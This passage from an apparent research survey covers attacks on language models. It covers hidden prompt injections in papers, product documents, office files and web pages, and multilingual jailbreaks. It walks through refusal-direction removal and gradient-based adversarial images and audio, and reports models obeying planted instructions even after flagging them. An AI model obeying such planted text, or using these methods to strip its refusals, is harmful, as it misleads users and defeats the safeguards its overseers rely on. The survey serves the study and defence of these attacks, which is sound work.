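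Smithsonian Magazine reported that one co-author, a professor at Waseda University in Japan, defended the text as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI, while the biologist Gitanjali Yadav called such messages misconduct. The defence is weak, since an instruction to praise the paper helps the author and does nothing to expose the reviewer. Such instructions don't always work. They had no effect in an informal test described in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

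The machine-learning conference ICML has since used the technique on its reviewers, hiding instructions in the papers it sent out in 2026. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the instructions subtly influenced any review that a language model wrote from the file. The organisers acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. ICML rejected just under 500 papers over breaches of its reviewing rules, according to The Transmitter, a news site for neuroscientists. So hidden text steered models in everyday use hundreds of times. The success rate can't be calculated from this case, because nobody knows how many reviewers used AI without being caught, and ICML said that the method was easy to get round.

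The main controlled experiment in several languages also used ICML papers. In *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025) made four altered copies of each of 484 accepted papers. Each copy contained a hidden sentence in English, Japanese, Chinese or Arabic telling the reviewer to reject the paper and give it a low score. A Llama 3 model read the extracted text of the originals and the copies, gave each a score out of 10 and chose one of six decisions, from strong reject to strong accept.

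| Language of the instruction | Average change in score | Harsher decision | Lost an "accept" | Went from "accept" to "strong reject" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −6.16 | 99.2% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99.0% | 52.3% | 42.4% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 88.0% | 51.9% | 22.1% |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 19.8% | 18.4% | 0.0% |

Under the study's formulas, every percentage is a share of the 484 papers. The share that lost an acceptance is almost the same for English, Japanese and Chinese, which suggests that the model originally recommended accepting only about 53% of the papers. If so, the instruction overturned nearly every acceptance in all three languages, and the languages differed mainly in how harsh the new decision was.

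The Arabic instruction had no significant effect on scores, yet 18.4% of the papers were no longer accepted once it was added, about a third of those accepted without it. Other papers received more lenient decisions. The model's settings ruled out random variation between runs, so adding an Arabic sentence was enough to change some decisions in either direction. A control with a harmless hidden sentence in each language would have shown how many decisions change regardless of what the sentence says.

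Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to follow instructions less reliably in Arabic, which would be another case of safety-by-failure. But the sentence may also have been damaged before it reached the model, since it was machine-translated and extraction software sometimes scrambles right-to-left scripts. The paper reports no check of the translation or the extraction.

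Some features of the design limit what we can conclude about real reviewing. The model saw only the first 6,000 characters of each paper, and the instruction was on the first page, so the cutoff was unlikely to remove it. The model had to answer in exactly two lines, so it could not report the hidden sentence. The instruction also asked for rejection, while real authors who hide instructions ask for praise, and papers with high scores have much more room to fall than to rise. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) tests something closer to the real incentive. It used 200 accepted and rejected papers, and its score gives much more weight to turning a rejection into an acceptance than to slightly better marks.

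### PDFs, product documents and office files

Newer benchmarks use many more files but test different things. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, generated 29,322 PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions. They tested detectors, not whether a model obeys the instructions. A detector based only on which words occurred in a file scored perfectly on new files but failed checks designed to catch shortcuts, so it had probably learned traces of how the files were made. A detector that combined the text with the PDF's structure correctly classified 95.9% of files in a set where each file with an instruction had a harmless counterpart. All the original documents were single pages based on 14 templates, and the researchers don't claim that the result would hold for real files.

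*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) measured how often models obeyed instructions planted in industrial product documents, which they used for jobs such as customs classification and quality control. The instructions succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%). The average success rate varied little between jobs, from 59.0% to 70.4%, and depended more on the attacker's goal. Instructions to falsify information were the most successful in every job, at 74% to 97%, while attempts to break the output's format or extract data succeeded 61% to 71% of the time.

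An attacker can also mislead a system without an instruction, by using a document that a person and an extraction tool would read differently. Li made five such Office documents. One was a budget spreadsheet that displayed a total of $1,000 but stored 1,000,000. Another was a slide that appeared to say that a contractor would compensate a client, but the tool read its text boxes in the opposite order. An attack counted as successful if the system gave the false reading without mentioning any discrepancy.

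In October 2026, Li tested these documents on four chat assistants and four coding agents, with ten attempts per document. The attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 attempts. Among the chat assistants, they succeeded every time against Gemini, 80% of the time against both Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and 40% of the time against ChatGPT. Among the coding agents, the success rate ranged from 22% against Google's Antigravity to 86% against GitHub Copilot CLI.

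The differences came mainly from how each product read the file. Claude's chat assistant was misled in 80% of attempts and Claude Code, a coding agent from the same company, in 24%, because Claude Code usually unpacked the file and inspected its parts. Li also gave three recent models the text extracted from four of the documents. All three gave the false answer every time, but they answered correctly every time when the text came from a clean version. Models given only the extracted text therefore had little chance of avoiding the error. The tests used so few documents that the percentages may not hold for Office documents in general.

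### Web pages and attackers who try again

Most of these tests use instructions that researchers invented. Chen and colleagues instead collected most of their instructions from pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They rebuilt the pages to remove private information, left the planted instructions unchanged and paired each page with a clean copy. The collection has 38,675 pairs, and 32,187 of them contain instructions found on real websites. Each page comes in three text formats and as a screenshot.

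Models sometimes followed hidden instructions even when they could recognise them as attacks. Fifteen models carried out a task on each page and, in a separate test, judged whether the page contained an attack. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an instruction, it had flagged the page in the other test. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged the page and followed the instruction on 19.7% of pages, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on 2.0%.

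Chen and colleagues then let an automated attacker revise the instructions after each failure, with up to 64 attempts per task:

| Agent | Success on the first attempt | Success within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% |

Some of this increase could come from extra attempts alone. For an attacker who only repeats the original instructions 64 times, the formula for repeated attempts gives an upper limit of about 32% for Kimi K2 and 73% for Claude Sonnet 5. Revision clearly helped against Kimi K2, but the result for Claude Sonnet 5 is below the limit for repetition, so we can't tell how much revision contributed there.

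The first-attempt figure for Claude Sonnet 5 is also puzzlingly low, because the same model followed at least 19.7% of the instructions in the earlier test. In that test, an LLM judge decided whether the model had followed the instruction, while the later test used a fixed check that required the attacker's whole goal to be met. The tasks and tools differed too, but a tenfold gap on the same benchmark suggests that injection rates from different studies can't be reliably compared.

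### When the page is in another language

In 24.4% of the page-instruction pairs that Chen and colleagues collected, the planted instruction shared no language with the page around it. The most common mismatch was an English instruction on a page in another language. English appears in 89% of the instructions but only 78% of the pages. Hindi appears on 365 pages but in only 18 instructions, and Bengali appears on 39 pages but in no instructions. Attackers may prefer English, but the collection can't prove this because the tools used to build it may have missed instructions in Hindi or Bengali. An automatic classifier and a list of text patterns selected the pages, and three language models then voted on which to keep.

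*Hidden in Memory* (2026) gives little evidence that AI models find an English instruction easier to ignore when the document around it is in another language. It tested attempts to plant false information in the long-term memory of AI assistants, using 200 translated documents, ten in each of 20 languages, with the planted instructions left in English. The stronger of two attacks succeeded in 66.0% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 87.5 to 99.5% on five other recent models. The weaker attack succeeded at most 1% of the time on Claude and two GPT models, but 62.5 to 77.0% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ten documents per language are too few to compare the languages.

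*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* separates the languages more fully, but the attacker is the user, and the pages contain no planted instructions. The user makes a harmful request and gives the address of a page that would help with it. The model decides whether to open the page, then writes an answer. The researchers varied the language of the request, the page and the answer separately, using 296 requests and ten models. Four were closed commercial models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) and six were open.

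The language of the request strongly affected the models' first decision, whether to open the page. On average, they opened it for 46.9% of requests in English and 67.4% in the six other languages. For the closed models, the rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, while the rate for harmless requests stayed at about 95% in both languages.

Translating only the page had much less effect. With the request still in English, the researchers compared answers based on the English page with answers based on versions in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili:

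| English page → translated page | Refused | Gave harmful help | Cited language difficulty (translated page) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four closed models | 49.1% → 43.2% | 45.2% → 42.7% | 9.0% |
| Four smaller open models | 21.6% → 14.1% | 68.9% → 74.0% | 3.0% |
| Two larger open models | 31.6% → 33.4% | 56.6% → 50.3% | 5.8% |

On translated pages, the closed models' refusals fell by 5.9 percentage points, but harmful help fell too. Answers that cited difficulty with the page's language rose by more than refusals fell, so some refusals seem to have been replaced by failures to understand the page. A tester who measured only refusals would conclude that translation had made these models less safe, while measuring only harmful help would suggest that it had made them slightly safer.

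The rise in harm among the smaller open models depends on how the answers are weighted. The table pools all the answers, which gives more weight to models that opened more pages. When each model counts equally, harm in this group falls by 0.9 points. The results for the two larger models are hard to interpret because their length limits differed between English and translated pages. An automatic judge sorted the answers into refusals and language problems, and no human checked the labels.

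The language of the answer mattered more than the language of the page. The closed models answered the English request in English about 95% of the time, even after reading a translated page. They gave harmful answers 50.3% of the time when told to answer in English and 57.4% when told to answer in the page's language. The rise was 12.3 points for Chinese and Hindi but only 1.4 points for Igbo and Swahili, where it could be due to chance.

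### How little has been tested outside English

Few tests of planted instructions go beyond English, and each covers only part of the problem. Theocharopoulos and colleagues varied the language of the instruction, but tested only one model and used only extracted text. *Hidden in Memory* varied the language of the document but not of the instruction. *MIPIAD* (2026) provides training data in English and Bangla for detectors. Vo, Tuong and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, studied instructions that cross languages, but only against models that judge how relevant a text is to a search. Chen and colleagues recorded the languages of every page and instruction but did not report results by language.

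None of these studies tests the same non-English instruction in both extracted text and a page image, so we don't know whether reading pages as images protects a model equally well in every language. The results for typographic images suggest it doesn't, since a model can obey only the instructions it can read. We also can't tell whether the Arabic instruction failed because of Arabic, Llama 3 or the extraction software. Repeating that experiment on several current models, and checking that the instruction reaches each one intact, would answer the question with fairly little work.

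## Evidence from inside the models

A model that gives unsafe help in Yoruba may have failed to detect that the request was harmful, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. The response looks the same in both cases. Researchers with white-box access can look for the difference in the model's internal vectors, and can change those vectors to see whether the model's behaviour changes. They can also calculate how to alter an image or recording so that the model fails.

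### Three explanations for uneven safeguards

"Mismatched generalisation" means a model's safety training covers fewer situations than its abilities do. A model learns languages and formats from a huge amount of general data but learns to refuse from far fewer examples, most of them in English text. It may therefore understand a Swahili request about the blue box well enough to answer it, but not refuse it as it would in English.

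Another explanation is that the problem begins in pretraining, the stage at which the model learns from general text. If that text contained little Swahili, the model may represent Swahili sentences too vaguely to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which would make safety training less effective in Swahili.

For images and speech, the encoder may also be a cause, if its vectors convey the request but differ too much from those of typed text to trigger a refusal.

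| Explanation | Expected inside the model | Expected in the responses | Expected remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched generalisation | Harmful and harmless requests look different, but refusal doesn't follow | Competent harmful answers | Safety training in more languages and input types |
| Weak representation | Harmful and harmless requests look alike | More irrelevant answers as well as more harmful ones | More general training data in the language |
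| Encoder placement | A weaker refusal signal than for the same words typed | More harmful answers than to the same words typed | Safety training with images and speech |

All three could be true of the same model.

### Safety training helped weaker languages less

*The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to explain why models give more harmful responses in low-resource languages. The researchers sent GPT-4 translated harmful requests in nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages. Among the relevant responses, at most 2% were harmful in each high-resource language, compared with 25 to 38% in the low-resource ones. Irrelevant responses made up 18 to 35% of all responses in the low-resource languages and 2% or less in the high-resource ones.

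They then took Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta that had not yet had safety training, and trained it on safety examples translated into five high-resource and five low-resource languages. The harmful share of relevant responses was:

| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Trained on examples of good answers | 57.4% | 70.6% |
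| Then trained with a reward model | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

The languages differed little before safety training, which then opened the gap. This happened even with equal amounts of training data in each language, so a lack of safety examples was probably not the whole cause. The reward model, which scores answers during training, chose the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, no better than chance. Shen and colleagues concluded that the cause probably lay in pretraining.

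Shen and colleagues' direct test of that idea gives it little support. A version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining was 2.4 percentage points less harmful in both language groups after the same safety training, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points. The training examples also came from a small translation program, and bad translations alone could explain why the model learned so little from examples in low-resource languages. More recent safety training by Neuwinger and colleagues carried over to languages missing from its data, so the obstacle that Shen and colleagues met in Llama 2 isn't permanent.

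### How researchers find a refusal direction

A language model processes its vectors in a series of layers. To find out how it represents a refusal, researchers run many harmful and harmless requests through it, record the vectors at one layer and subtract one average from the other:

r = average vector for harmful requests − average vector for harmless requests

The result is often called the refusal direction. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. If the harmless average is (1, 1) and the harmful average is (4, 5), the difference r is (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the unit direction u = (0.6, 0.8). A new request with the vector (5, 4) has a score along this direction of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2. To remove the direction, researchers subtract 6.2 × u, which leaves (1.28, −0.96), whose score is zero. To strengthen it, they add a multiple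 of u.

If refusal depends on this direction, removing it should make the model answer harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse. An experiment like this is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers change one thing inside the model and observe the effect.

### Does one direction work in every language?

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* reports such experiments in 14 languages. Removing the direction found in English made models comply with most harmful requests in the other languages too. Removing directions found in German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, raising compliance to near or above 90% in languages where the models normally refused. Adding a direction cut compliance to about zero in most languages, but it worked less well in Yoruba, where Google's Gemma 2 9B still complied with 28% of harmful requests, down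 from 58%.

If the same direction controls refusal in every language, something else must explain why the models fail in particular languages. The paper's explanation is that the models' internal representations of harmful and harmless requests are less distinct outside English. It measures this with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when two groups of vectors form tight, separate clusters and close to 0 when they overlap. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. Yet the model complied with most harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German, so separation measured this way doesn't predict which languages are unsafe.

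Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language of the 14. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on one model, Qwen2.5 14B, with three more:

| Language | Harmful requests answered | After adding the English direction | English requests answered after removing this language's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% | 93% |
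| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 6% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 33% |

Without any intervention, Qwen answered 5% of harmful requests in English. Compared with that baseline, the Belarusian direction controlled refusal in English almost completely, and the Bashkir one had almost no effect. Ivanova concludes that if a model rarely refuses in a language, the direction taken from that language doesn't reliably change refusal in any language. The Tajik results fit this conclusion less well, because removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%.

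The directions may be weak partly because they were computed from too few examples. The original method discards harmful requests that the model is not inclined to refuse. If Ivanova kept that step, few Bashkir or Tajik requests can have been left to average. Adding the English direction halved compliance in both languages, so Qwen can refuse in them. That doesn't show that it recognised the harm, because adding a direction strongly enough can make a model refuse harmless requests too.

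### Recognised but not refused

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested recognition of harmful requests separately from refusal. The three open models they tested refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Amharic, Khmer and Yoruba. The researchers computed a single direction from the high-resource languages and scored every request along it. In most languages, including some in which the models seldom refused, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one was above 0.85 (guessing would give 0.5).

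So information about harm was usually present, but harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall, perhaps too low to trigger refusal. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language to adjust the threshold, then strengthened the direction for requests above it and removed it for the rest. Refusals of harmful requests in the six languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%. The method requires access to the model's internal vectors but no retraining.

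The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, 94% were harmful requests that the adjusted threshold had missed. In Qwen, about two-thirds were requests that the method had correctly identified, but strengthening the direction still didn't make the model refuse.

This evidence is weaker because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. The direction might partly reflect differences in subject or phrasing, which would also make the two sets easy to separate. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, reduced this problem by pairing each of 100 harmful requests with a similar harmless one. They studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

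In the middle of the model, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The English signal was stronger, with a length of 37.4 compared with 22 to 25 for the Indian languages. When the researchers added the harm direction at every step of Sarvam's writing, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of those harmful requests.

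The languages diverged nearer the output. Sarvam sends each token to a few of its 128 "experts", which are specialised parts of the network. Of the ten experts most associated with harmful requests in English, each Indian language shared five to seven in the middle of the model but at most two in the last layer. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that this divergence stops the signal from leading to a refusal, though the evidence is only correlational.

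Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, obtained results that seem to contradict these. They calculated how much of the English refusal direction survives in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili:

share retained = (r for English · r for the other language) ÷ (r for English · r for English)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The share was below 10% for nearly every combination of language and model, with the clear exception of Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

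A small share is compatible with good recognition. Suppose that harmful requests score 10 points above harmless ones in English and 1 point above them in Hausa. The share retained is 10%, but if Hausa scores vary by only a fraction of a point, they still separate the two groups almost perfectly. This can't explain negative results such as the −7% share for Amharic in Llama, where harmful requests scored lower than harmless ones on average. But Aziz and colleagues found scores well above chance in every language they tested, including Amharic in Llama.

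The two groups used different prompts and examined different layers. Aziz and colleagues derived their direction from ten languages combined and chose the layer where removing it most reduced refusals. Oppong and colleagues used the English direction alone and measured only vectors, without checking which requests the models refused. The interventions therefore deserve more weight. They suggest that mismatched generalisation explains many failures in languages that a model handles reasonably well, such as Hindi in Sarvam. Weak representation remains a plausible cause of failures in other languages. In Amharic, Qwen2.5 7B refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so it was no more likely to refuse a request that was harmful.

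### Refusing speech and images

In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) examined where refusal arises when a request is spoken. They used a synthetic voice to read five open models 588 harmful requests and 588 harmless ones from the same subject areas. They then removed the direction that separated the two groups, either where the audio enters the language model or at a layer inside it. They measured how strongly the model favoured opening words typical of a refusal, such as "Sorry", over words such as "Sure".

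In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction at layer 16 of 28 lowered this measure from 6.85 to −0.25, while removing it at the audio interface lowered the measure by 0.01. The other models also depended much more on the language model than on the interface. During spoken requests, removing a direction computed from typed requests had 99% of the effect of removing the speech direction, so clear speech seems to rely on much the same refusal mechanism as text.

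That is evidence against encoder placement as a general explanation for speech, but the recordings were clear and synthetic. Accented, distorted or code-switched speech could still produce vectors that don't trigger the refusal mechanism. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the drop shrank from 7.10 to 1.79 when Foo and Lee computed the direction with naturally worded harmless requests instead of templated ones. Changing the likely opening words didn't always change the answer. The intervention turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but none of DeSTA2.5's.

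The evidence for encoder placement is better where adding a meaningless attachment makes a model's answers to the same typed request less safe. Silence had this effect in most of the open speech models tested by Savoldi and colleagues, and random noise had it in the image models tested by Shi and colleagues. Neither attachment makes a request harder to understand or changes its language. A vision model's refusal signal can also depend on what a picture shows. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) reports that the signal in Qwen3-VL-32B was far weaker for images that conveyed a harmful object indirectly than for images that showed it openly.

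### How a gradient attack works

The interventions so far changed vectors inside the model, which an ordinary user can't do. A gradient attack instead computes a change to the input. It starts from the loss, a measure of how unlikely the model considers a particular answer:

J = −Σ log P(next word | image, prompt, earlier words), summed over the words of the answer

To cause an error, the attacker raises J for the correct answer. To obtain a particular answer, the attacker lowers J for that answer, which in a jailbreak is a harmful one. The gradient gives the slope of J for every pixel, that is, how much J would rise if the pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker moves all the pixels a small step, calculates the slopes again and repeats:

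new δ = clip(δ + α × sign(gradient of J))

Here δ is the change made so far and α is the step size. "Sign" keeps only whether each slope goes up or down, and "clip" limits each pixel's total change to at most ε. Image files usually store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight levels, about 3% of the range.

Take an invented image with two pixels, and call the changes to them a and b. The model's probability of correctly answering "blue box" is p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ), where

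s = 2 − 0.2a + 0.1b − 0.03ab

and J = −ln p. The slope of s is −0.2 − 0.03b for the first pixel and 0.1 − 0.03a for the second. J rises when s falls, so the attacker moves each pixel against its slope. With steps of 4 and a limit of 8, the attack goes as follows:

| Step | a | b | Probability of the correct answer | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 1 | +4 | −4 | 78% | 0.25 |
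| 2 | +8 | 0 | 60% | 0.51 |
| 3 | +8 | +4 | 46% | 0.78 |
| 4 | +8 | +8 | 33% | 1.12 |

At first the attacker darkens the second pixel because its slope is 0.1. Once a reaches 4, that slope becomes −0.02, and the attacker has to brighten it instead. In the third step, a would reach 12, but the limit keeps it at 8. A single step of 8 in the initial direction would have left the probability at 82%, which is why attackers recalculate the gradient after every small step.

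### Images computed in one language

Malik and colleagues attacked PALO and PARROT with a version of this method that adjusts its own step size, using 100 steps and a limit of 8/255. They raised J for the correct description of an image in one language, then asked the models for descriptions in the other languages.

Adversarial images computed in any one language damaged PALO's descriptions in all the languages tested. Even attacks computed in Bengali, one of its weaker languages, carried over to English and French, so a developer can't protect such a model by fixing one language at a time. One would expect this if the perturbation mainly corrupts the output of the vision encoder, which processes the image the same way whatever the language of the prompt.

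Attacks computed in English worked best for short descriptions, followed by those computed in other languages that the models knew well, such as Chinese. This test used English descriptions, which may have favoured attacks computed in English. For longer descriptions, attacks computed in English and Chinese again worked best on PARROT, but on PALO the languages were about equally effective. Longer answers give the attack more words to work on, which may have made up for PALO's weaker knowledge of some languages.

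In a separate jailbreak test with no limit on pixel changes, the researchers computed images that made abusive sentences more likely and sent them with translated prompts. Both models produced unsafe text in every language tested, including PALO in Urdu and Bengali, where safety-by-failure had kept its unsafe answers to typed requests rare. Both models adapt the same English-centred design, so the results may not hold for models trained on many languages from the start.

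### Attacks computed on sound

The method works the same way on sound, with a recording's samples in place of pixels. According to *Sparse Tokens Suffice* (2026), the attacker usually tries to maximise the probability that the response begins with a chosen phrase, hoping that harmful content follows. Foo and Lee's results suggest one reason such an attack can fail to produce harmful content: a model may become more likely to open agreeably and still not give a harmful answer.

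*AudioJailbreak* (2025) reports attacks computed on eight open speech models and tested on those eight and two others. Success varied greatly depending on which model the attack was computed on and which it was tested on. Recordings made on other models worked less well on Qwen2-Audio than on most models. They failed every time against OpenAI's closed GPT-4o-Audio, even in a test that assumed a strong attacker, which could be due to OpenAI's safety training or its filters. There seem to be no comparisons between languages, like the one by Malik and colleagues, for computed attacks on speech.

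### Do the attacks work on closed models?

An image computed on open models may also work on a closed one, but how often it does depends heavily on the attacker's aim.

Attackers can often make closed models misdescribe pictures. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an attack that alters an image so that a model describes it as a different picture the attacker chose. It succeeded 66.7% of the time on average against three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. A similar attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded 69.2% of the time against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against Claude 4.7, so the newer version was no more resistant to it.

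The success rate depends on how closely the description must match the chosen picture. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the similarity reached 0.9 on a scale up to 1, and the best method succeeded 3 to 15% of the time on closed models. On Claude Opus 4.6 it succeeded 12.1% of the time, with an average similarity of 0.61. The attack with the 66.7% success rate had a lower average similarity, 0.54. If two-thirds of its results had reached 0.9, the average would have been at least 0.60, so that test must have used a lower threshold. The gap between 12% and 67% therefore doesn't show that either attack was better.

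Jailbreaks carry over less reliably, probably because the altered image has to overcome safety training as well as mislead the encoder. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tests images designed to work with many different requests on more than 40 models. Images computed on one model rarely worked on others. They partly worked when the models started from identical parameters and differed only in additional training. The paper suggests that how a model feeds visual information into its language model largely determines whether an attack carries over.

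Later attacks have worked somewhat better. In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), jailbreak images computed on an open Qwen model had average success rates of 17% on GPT-4o, 30% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models. On Gemini, the rate ranged from 11% to 59% depending on the set of requests. The paper compares these rates with those of an earlier attack (6 to 12%) but does not compare them with rates for the same requests sent with an ordinary picture, so some of the requests may have succeeded without the perturbation.

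### Robust encoders and random changes to the image

Developers can respond by training a vision encoder on attacked images, so that small changes to pixels have less effect on its vectors. This is called adversarial training. The inner part of the calculation finds the most damaging δ within the limit, and the outer part adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the resulting loss:

minimise over θ [ maximum over δ of J(θ, image + δ) ]

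A companion study, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026), built such encoders into LLaVA, an open model for images and text. Earlier defences had kept the robust encoder close to the original so that developers could swap it into an existing model. Dropping that restriction and training the rest of LLaVA around the new encoder raised accuracy on questions about attacked images by an average of 11.7%. It also improved descriptions by 28 points on CIDEr, a measure of how closely they match descriptions written by people. The encoders that worked best had been adversarially trained on very large collections of images with text. The new models also produced much less toxic text in response to jailbreak images, even though they had not been trained against jailbreaks.

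The main drawback of adversarial training is the computing power it needs, since every training step requires an attack. A developer also can't simply add the robust encoder to a finished model. Adversarial training made LLaVA worse on both attacked and unaltered images when training started from its ordinary encoder, but added a further 4.3% in accuracy on questions when it started from a robust one.

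Another defence, which takes less computation, makes strong random changes to each image before the model processes it. These changes disrupt the precise pattern the attacker computed. In testing, they raised an ordinary model's performance on attacked images from almost nothing to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on unaltered images. But the attacker in the test was assumed to know everything about the model except the random changes. An attacker who knows what kinds of change to expect can look for a perturbation that survives most of them. Neither defence is likely to stop a typographic image, because a model that reads signs and documents for its users must still be able to read the words in them.

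## Tests by native speakers

Most experiments so far have used prompts translated from English and an LLM judge to label the answers. Native speakers can improve both steps because they know how people would phrase a request and can tell whether an answer is harmful, evasive or nonsense.

Some harms are obvious only to people who know the local culture. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), by the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a participant who asked a model for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunkard an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one. The Singaporean participant recognised these as local racial stereotypes, which a foreign reader would probably miss.

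*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Canadian testers prepared prompts in Cantonese. The translation software kept slipping into Mandarin, so a native speaker had to correct its output heavily. The testers chose Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some prompts invalid as tests of misuse. The same exercise found that models answering in French, Korean, Japanese or Farsi often avoided refusing directly, which would be impolite. A program that searches for stock refusal phrases could easily miss these indirect refusals.

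### Translated, adapted and natively written prompts

Suppose the forbidden request is "Tell me how to open the blue box at the Chicago post office" and the tester wants a Hausa version. There are three ways to get one:

- **Translated:** the Hausa sentence still asks about the post office in Chicago.
- **Culturally adapted:** the request moves to a post office in Kano, a city where most people speak Hausa.
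- **Natively written:** a Hausa speaker starts without an English original and may ask about something that no English collection mentions.

Translation is best for comparing languages because it keeps the request the same. Natively written prompts can cover local harms but have no English counterpart for comparison. Adaptation is a compromise between the two, but it can change how harmful or persuasive a request is.

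Many prompts with local content are still first written in English. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) adapted 172 existing prompts to Nigeria and wrote 228 new ones, all in English. They then translated them into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested guard models with harmful queries from 155 African experts in fields such as healthcare.

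### Live conversations in four African languages

An automated test can follow a script but can't easily react to the model's replies. Marx and Dunaiski found that single translated messages rarely worked. They also compared scripted conversations with live ones in Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu. For the scripts, they used Google Translate to translate 537 English conversations in which earlier testers had jailbroken a model, and kept the 55 whose back-translations scored well above average. A program then sent the messages one by one to seven models, regardless of the replies.

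In the second test, native speakers corrected the first message of a conversation and then continued it themselves for up to ten messages, pursuing the original goal. They talked to three models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok. The share of conversations that produced a harmful response was:

| Language | Scripted | Live | Range between live testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | 79–94% |
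| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 87–91% |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | one tester |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 29–79% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 37–74% |

Overall, live testing raised the rate from 59.8% to 75.8%. The paper's conclusion gives slightly different totals (59.5% and 77.08%) and much larger gains for isiXhosa (28.6 points instead of about 12) and isiZulu (30.6 instead of about 13). The larger gains appear to come from the best tester in each language, who held only nine or eleven conversations with each model.

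Marx and Dunaiski blame poor machine translation for the scripts' low success rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu. The models gave more irrelevant and nonsensical replies in these languages, as one would expect if the messages had lost their meaning. Success rates also rose with translation quality, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92, although correlations this strong were probably calculated from averages for just a few languages. The best live testers, who could correct the wording, did far better than the scripts.

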